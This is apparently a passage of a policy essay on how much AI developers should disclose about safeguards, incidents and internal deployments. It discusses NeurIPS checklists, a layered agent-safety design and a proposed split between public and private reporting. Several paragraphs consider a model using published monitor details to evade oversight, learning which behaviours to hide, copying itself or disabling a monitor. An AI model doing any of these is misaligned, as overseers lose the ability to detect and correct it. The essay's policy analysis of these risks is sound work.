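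Nuclear regulators separate accidents from attacks. The documents on cooling a reactor can be mostly public, while the number of guards and their weapons stay secret. This separation is harder to copy in an AI system, where the same classifier may have to stop a deliberate attack and avoid refusing a student's homework question. A developer could still publish how often the classifier wrongly refuses homework questions and withhold the score at which it blocks an answer.

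AI developers also have more reason than reactor designers to worry about what readers do with a published design. A reader can try to get past a filter the same evening, from another country, and keep trying until the company notices, whereas someone who reads about a reactor's pumps still has to get into the plant. That justifies withholding some details of a filter, but not hiding accidents. The Tennessee leak suggests that a law should require companies to publish accident reports separately. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals of safety incidents, so readers won't be able to connect a failure with the safeguard that failed.

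The states recognise that officials may need to share information they withhold from the public. New York can pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to send confidential AI safety reports to other states. That would spare companies from submitting the same information repeatedly, but more people would have copies of the reports.

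### When a paper contains only a design

Academic researchers mostly follow the norms of conferences and journals. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and research groups, recommended that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers. It also recommended that research leaders consider those consequences early in a project and praise people who identify harmful ones, and that conferences create a separate review process for risky papers. The advice was mainly about who should think about harm and when, and included no general rule for deciding which details to leave out.

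NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks researchers to state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Researchers who release neither can answer "not applicable", even if the paper describes a design that somebody could misuse.

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argued in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an AI agent needs three separate safety checks, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the carer's instructions and the home's rules, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. The second compares the plan with current conditions and blocks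 a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements as it carries out the plan.

Each layer provides a guarantee that the next one relies on. If each guarantee holds with a probability of 99% (an invented figure), all three hold together with a probability of at least 97%, because the chances of failure can at most add up:

$$P(\text{all three hold}) \ge 1 - (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97$$

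Readers can check this reasoning without code, but they cannot tell from the paper whether a real layer would reach 99%. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities as an open problem, and they warn that using the architecture before solving the open problems could create false assurance.

They also answered "not applicable" to the questions about reproducing experiments and providing code, since the paper has no experiments and releases no code. These answers are correct as NeurIPS words the questions. The conference encourages researchers to release code but doesn't normally require it. It does expect some reasonable way to reproduce or verify a paper's results, such as giving registered researchers access to a closed model, but a paper that only proposes a design has no experimental results to verify.

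The checklist question on broader impacts should reveal a dangerous design, because under its guidelines researchers should point out any direct path to a harmful use. Bensalem and colleagues answer that their framework "constrains rather than enables harmful behaviour", and elsewhere in the checklist they write that the paper raises no dual-use concerns. That seems hasty, because the framework's first layer enforces whatever policies its operator writes, so Ball and Hackemann's worry about censorship applies to it. The risk from this paper is probably small, since a censor would still have to build the system and could find similar ideas elsewhere. But a conference that wanted to cover conceptual-only releases could ask whether the design itself has harmful uses, what the researchers left out and why.

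### Public summaries and private details

SB 53 requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models internally, but it doesn't specify what the summaries must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of what to include. They are mainly concerned with models that AI companies use for their own research, where a faulty or compromised model could affect its successors. They suggest giving the public a summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the more sensitive details.

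| Subject | Suitable for the public | For regulators and trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broad differences from the company's public models, and scores on a few standard tests | How much computing each use receives, if a summary would reveal too much |
| Use | The kinds of task the models do | The exact stages of training they work on, and how long they run without human direction |
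| Safeguards | A general account, or redacted documents | Specific monitors and classifiers, and how the company tests them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses and ways for staff to report problems | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards, which catch particular violations, from alignment practices, which are meant to shape how a model behaves. They argue that a company can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a specific weakness. Details of a monitor are riskier to publish, because an attacker or the model itself could use them to evade it. The distinction helps in deciding what to redact, but it covers only the risk of evasion. A description of an alignment method can still help a censor or speed up a rival's work, as the dispute over RLHF showed.

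One of their four priorities is for companies to disclose which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond. Outsiders need this to judge whether a company has overlooked a danger. This is a harder case because a future model may encounter the document in its training data and could learn which behaviours to hide. Publishing the general categories, such as attempts to copy itself or disable a monitor, probably adds little to what a capable model could guess. The exact signs that trigger an alarm belong in the private version.

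They recommend a new report after any significant change, and at least every 90 days. California's confidential quarterly summaries already follow a similar schedule, so a company could base its public report on them. Most of the work would then come at the start, when the company has to list its internal models and what they do.

The company would still supply the private version, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator may be unable to check it. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. California caps the fine at $1 million, which makes that argument less convincing, though a scandal could cost a company far more. Direct inspection would provide better protection. Charnock and colleagues point to a recent METR assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable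 internal models.

Charnock and colleagues leave later research to settle exactly which details belong in each version. Until then, they expect companies to decide for themselves, so a company with a weak safeguard can still choose whether to tell the public about it.
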